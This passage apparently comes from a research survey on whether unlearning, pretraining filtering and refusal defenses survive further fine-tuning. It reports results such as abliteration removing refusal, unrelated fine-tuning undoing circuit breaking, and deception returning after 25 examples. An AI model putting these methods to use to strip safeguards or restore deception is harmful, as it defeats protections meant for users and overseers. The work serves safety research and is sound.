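N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. A larger α made relearning slower but required more compute to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the compute. Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. On WMDP with a 2-billion-parameter model, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by about 5 percent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they used too little data for the repair.

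Filtering the pretraining data avoids the need to remove knowledge from the model later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that might teach dangerous biology. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining data, and the models showed no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

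O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its representations of harmful text. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological weapons quickly undid circuit breaking. It left the filtered models' scores unchanged because those models had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

Rosati and colleagues found a less favorable result for the strongly filtered model. It passed 60 percent on WMDP-Bio after an average of 126 steps at one learning rate, but at a lower rate it had reached only 48 percent after 510 steps. It still resisted for longer than any method in the table, but for far fewer than 10,000 steps. Differences in the test may explain part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, so they used only questions that resist such tricks. Some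 of the rapid improvement on the full test could come from the model learning test-taking tricks.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two safeguards complement each other. No combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

### When a behavior returns

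Keeping a model ignorant of rare technical facts is a promising way to prevent their misuse, because the model would have to get them from somewhere. A disposition such as honesty or refusal may be easier to teach again. Most of what a model needs to deceive people, for example, also helps it understand them, so no filter could remove it without badly damaging the model.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) measures how quickly deception returns. In the most resistant version of its method, the training that removes the behavior is also designed to resist attempts to restore it. After relearning from ten examples, the reasoning model QwQ was deceptive on only about 4 percent of new questions, but after 25 examples the rate was about 84 percent. On a second model, R1, the method still roughly halved the deception that returned after 25 examples.

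In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether linear edits survive further training. They built two edits into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed a direction associated with refusal, and the other strengthened a direction associated with short answers. They then trained the models further in ordinary ways, using either supervised fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table gives averages over the five models.

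| | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought back most of the refusals, although only about 0.1 percent of its examples contained one. Fine-tuning the unedited models raised their refusal rate only from 90 to 94 percent, so the data did not simply make every model refuse. The installed brevity lasted better on average, but two of the five models lost most or all of it. Glass and colleagues caution against using the last two columns to compare training methods, because the datasets also differed. They think the main factor is how strongly the training data reward the opposite behavior.

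On average, training restored only 0.4 percent of what the edit had removed from the weights along the chosen direction, and the amount restored did not correlate significantly with how much of the behavior returned. The models apparently produced the behavior in other ways, which the study doesn't identify. A developer who checked only whether the direction was still suppressed would have wrongly concluded that the removal had lasted. This matches the two-class example, in which ablation continues to delete x1 while training writes the concept into x2.

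### Spreading refusal more widely

A model may keep a behavior by accident after a direction is deleted, and developers can also try to train it to do so. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal is easy to remove because models refuse in short, formulaic sentences. They fine-tuned three models on longer responses, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They hoped this would spread refusal over more of the representation.

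After the most effective single direction was removed, ordinary versions of the models refused 14 to 21 percent of harmful requests, while versions trained on longer refusals still refused 91 to 97 percent. The removal also damaged the latter's other abilities more, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with those abilities. These results show that the versions trained on longer refusals resist a fixed edit, but the experiments did not include further training, so they don't show whether their refusal behavior would survive it.

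Several other defenses remove a direction only while the model trains. A single linear layer shows why this can have a lasting effect. Suppose the layer computes a score w·x, and direction ablation removes the component of x along a unit vector u during training. The gradient for w then has no component along u, so gradient descent changes w only in directions orthogonal to u. When the ablation is switched off, the component of x along u affects the score exactly as it did before training, and what the layer learned doesn't depend on that component. This holds only approximately in a full network, because other layers change too and optimizers such as Adam can change w along u even when the gradient has no component there. Later training without the ablation can also change w along u.

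Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, describe three defenses, ReFAT, ART and DeepRefusal, that train models to keep refusing after a direction estimated from average representations is removed. The refusal that persists doesn't depend on that direction. Brugere and colleagues object that the protection is specific to the direction used in training, while harmful and harmless requests remain easy to separate along other directions.

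INSEP therefore tries to make the two kinds of request overlap. It fine-tunes the model to reduce

d = (difference of the averages)² / (sum of the variances),

where both are measured along the current difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests. Dividing by the variances prevents the model from lowering d just by shrinking its representations. Other terms in the loss reward the model for keeping its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. In tests on eight models with five kinds of attack, INSEP had the best average score among seven defenses on a measure that also counts the quality of the responses. Brugere and colleagues treat harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat and did not test it.

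The INSEP paper also argues that LEACE would delete refusal along with the linear signal. This is plausible if the later layers stay fixed, because they learned to use that signal. But the paper's results suggest that a model can learn to refuse with much less of the signal.

However, a model could not refuse selectively if its representations were fully independent of whether a request is harmful. If it refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones, the distributions of the representations from which it computes its response must have a total variation distance of at least 0.9 between the two groups. INSEP can reduce the separation along one direction at the end of the prompt, but the representations must still differ in some other way.

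### Does a closer match last longer?

It is tempting to infer that transport repair must be more durable than linear erasure because it removes more. The argument has three steps:

1. Repair leaves less information about the concept in the representation.
2. Less information in the representation means less in the weights.
3. Less information in the weights means slower relearning.

The proofs support the first step when the match is exact. Results from filtering and distillation give the third step some support, but it doesn't always hold. SpecDef slows training without removing anything, and a model may learn a simple disposition from only a few examples even if its weights hold no trace of it.

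The second step lacks support. A repair map applied while the model runs doesn't change the weights. If a developer instead trains the weights until the representations match, the training may only suppress the path by which the concept reached them. The bilingual model in Lee and colleagues' experiment relearned quickly even though it closely matched the oracle's probabilities on individual texts, which is a more detailed match than equal distributions between two groups. But that experiment matched outputs, so matching representations at many layers could still work better.

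Where a change lies may matter more than how complete the match is. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) analyzes a simplified, linear model of training. It splits the representations of the material to be forgotten into perpendicular components and finds that relearning for T steps restores roughly a share

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

of the change along a component, where σ² measures the component's strength and c is a constant. If one component has 100 times the σ² of another, the weaker one has recovered less than 5 percent by the time the stronger one has recovered 99 percent. Unlearning also tends to change the strong components most, which would explain why it is so easy to reverse. The result assumes that the relearning data have the same strong components as the forgotten material. It gives no general advantage to transport, since the smallest repair may also lie mostly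 along strong components.

None of these studies applies a linear edit and a transport edit to the same model and compares how quickly further training undoes each one. The closest comparison is Quirke and Belrose's work on networks trained from scratch on erased images, where matching covariances as well as averages sometimes made the erased classes easier to learn. A direct test would apply each edit to a separate copy of one model, with the same loss of other abilities, and then fine-tune the copies on the same data. It would also need a model that had never learned the behavior, to tell whether slow relearning means that the behavior is gone or only that it is harder to reach.
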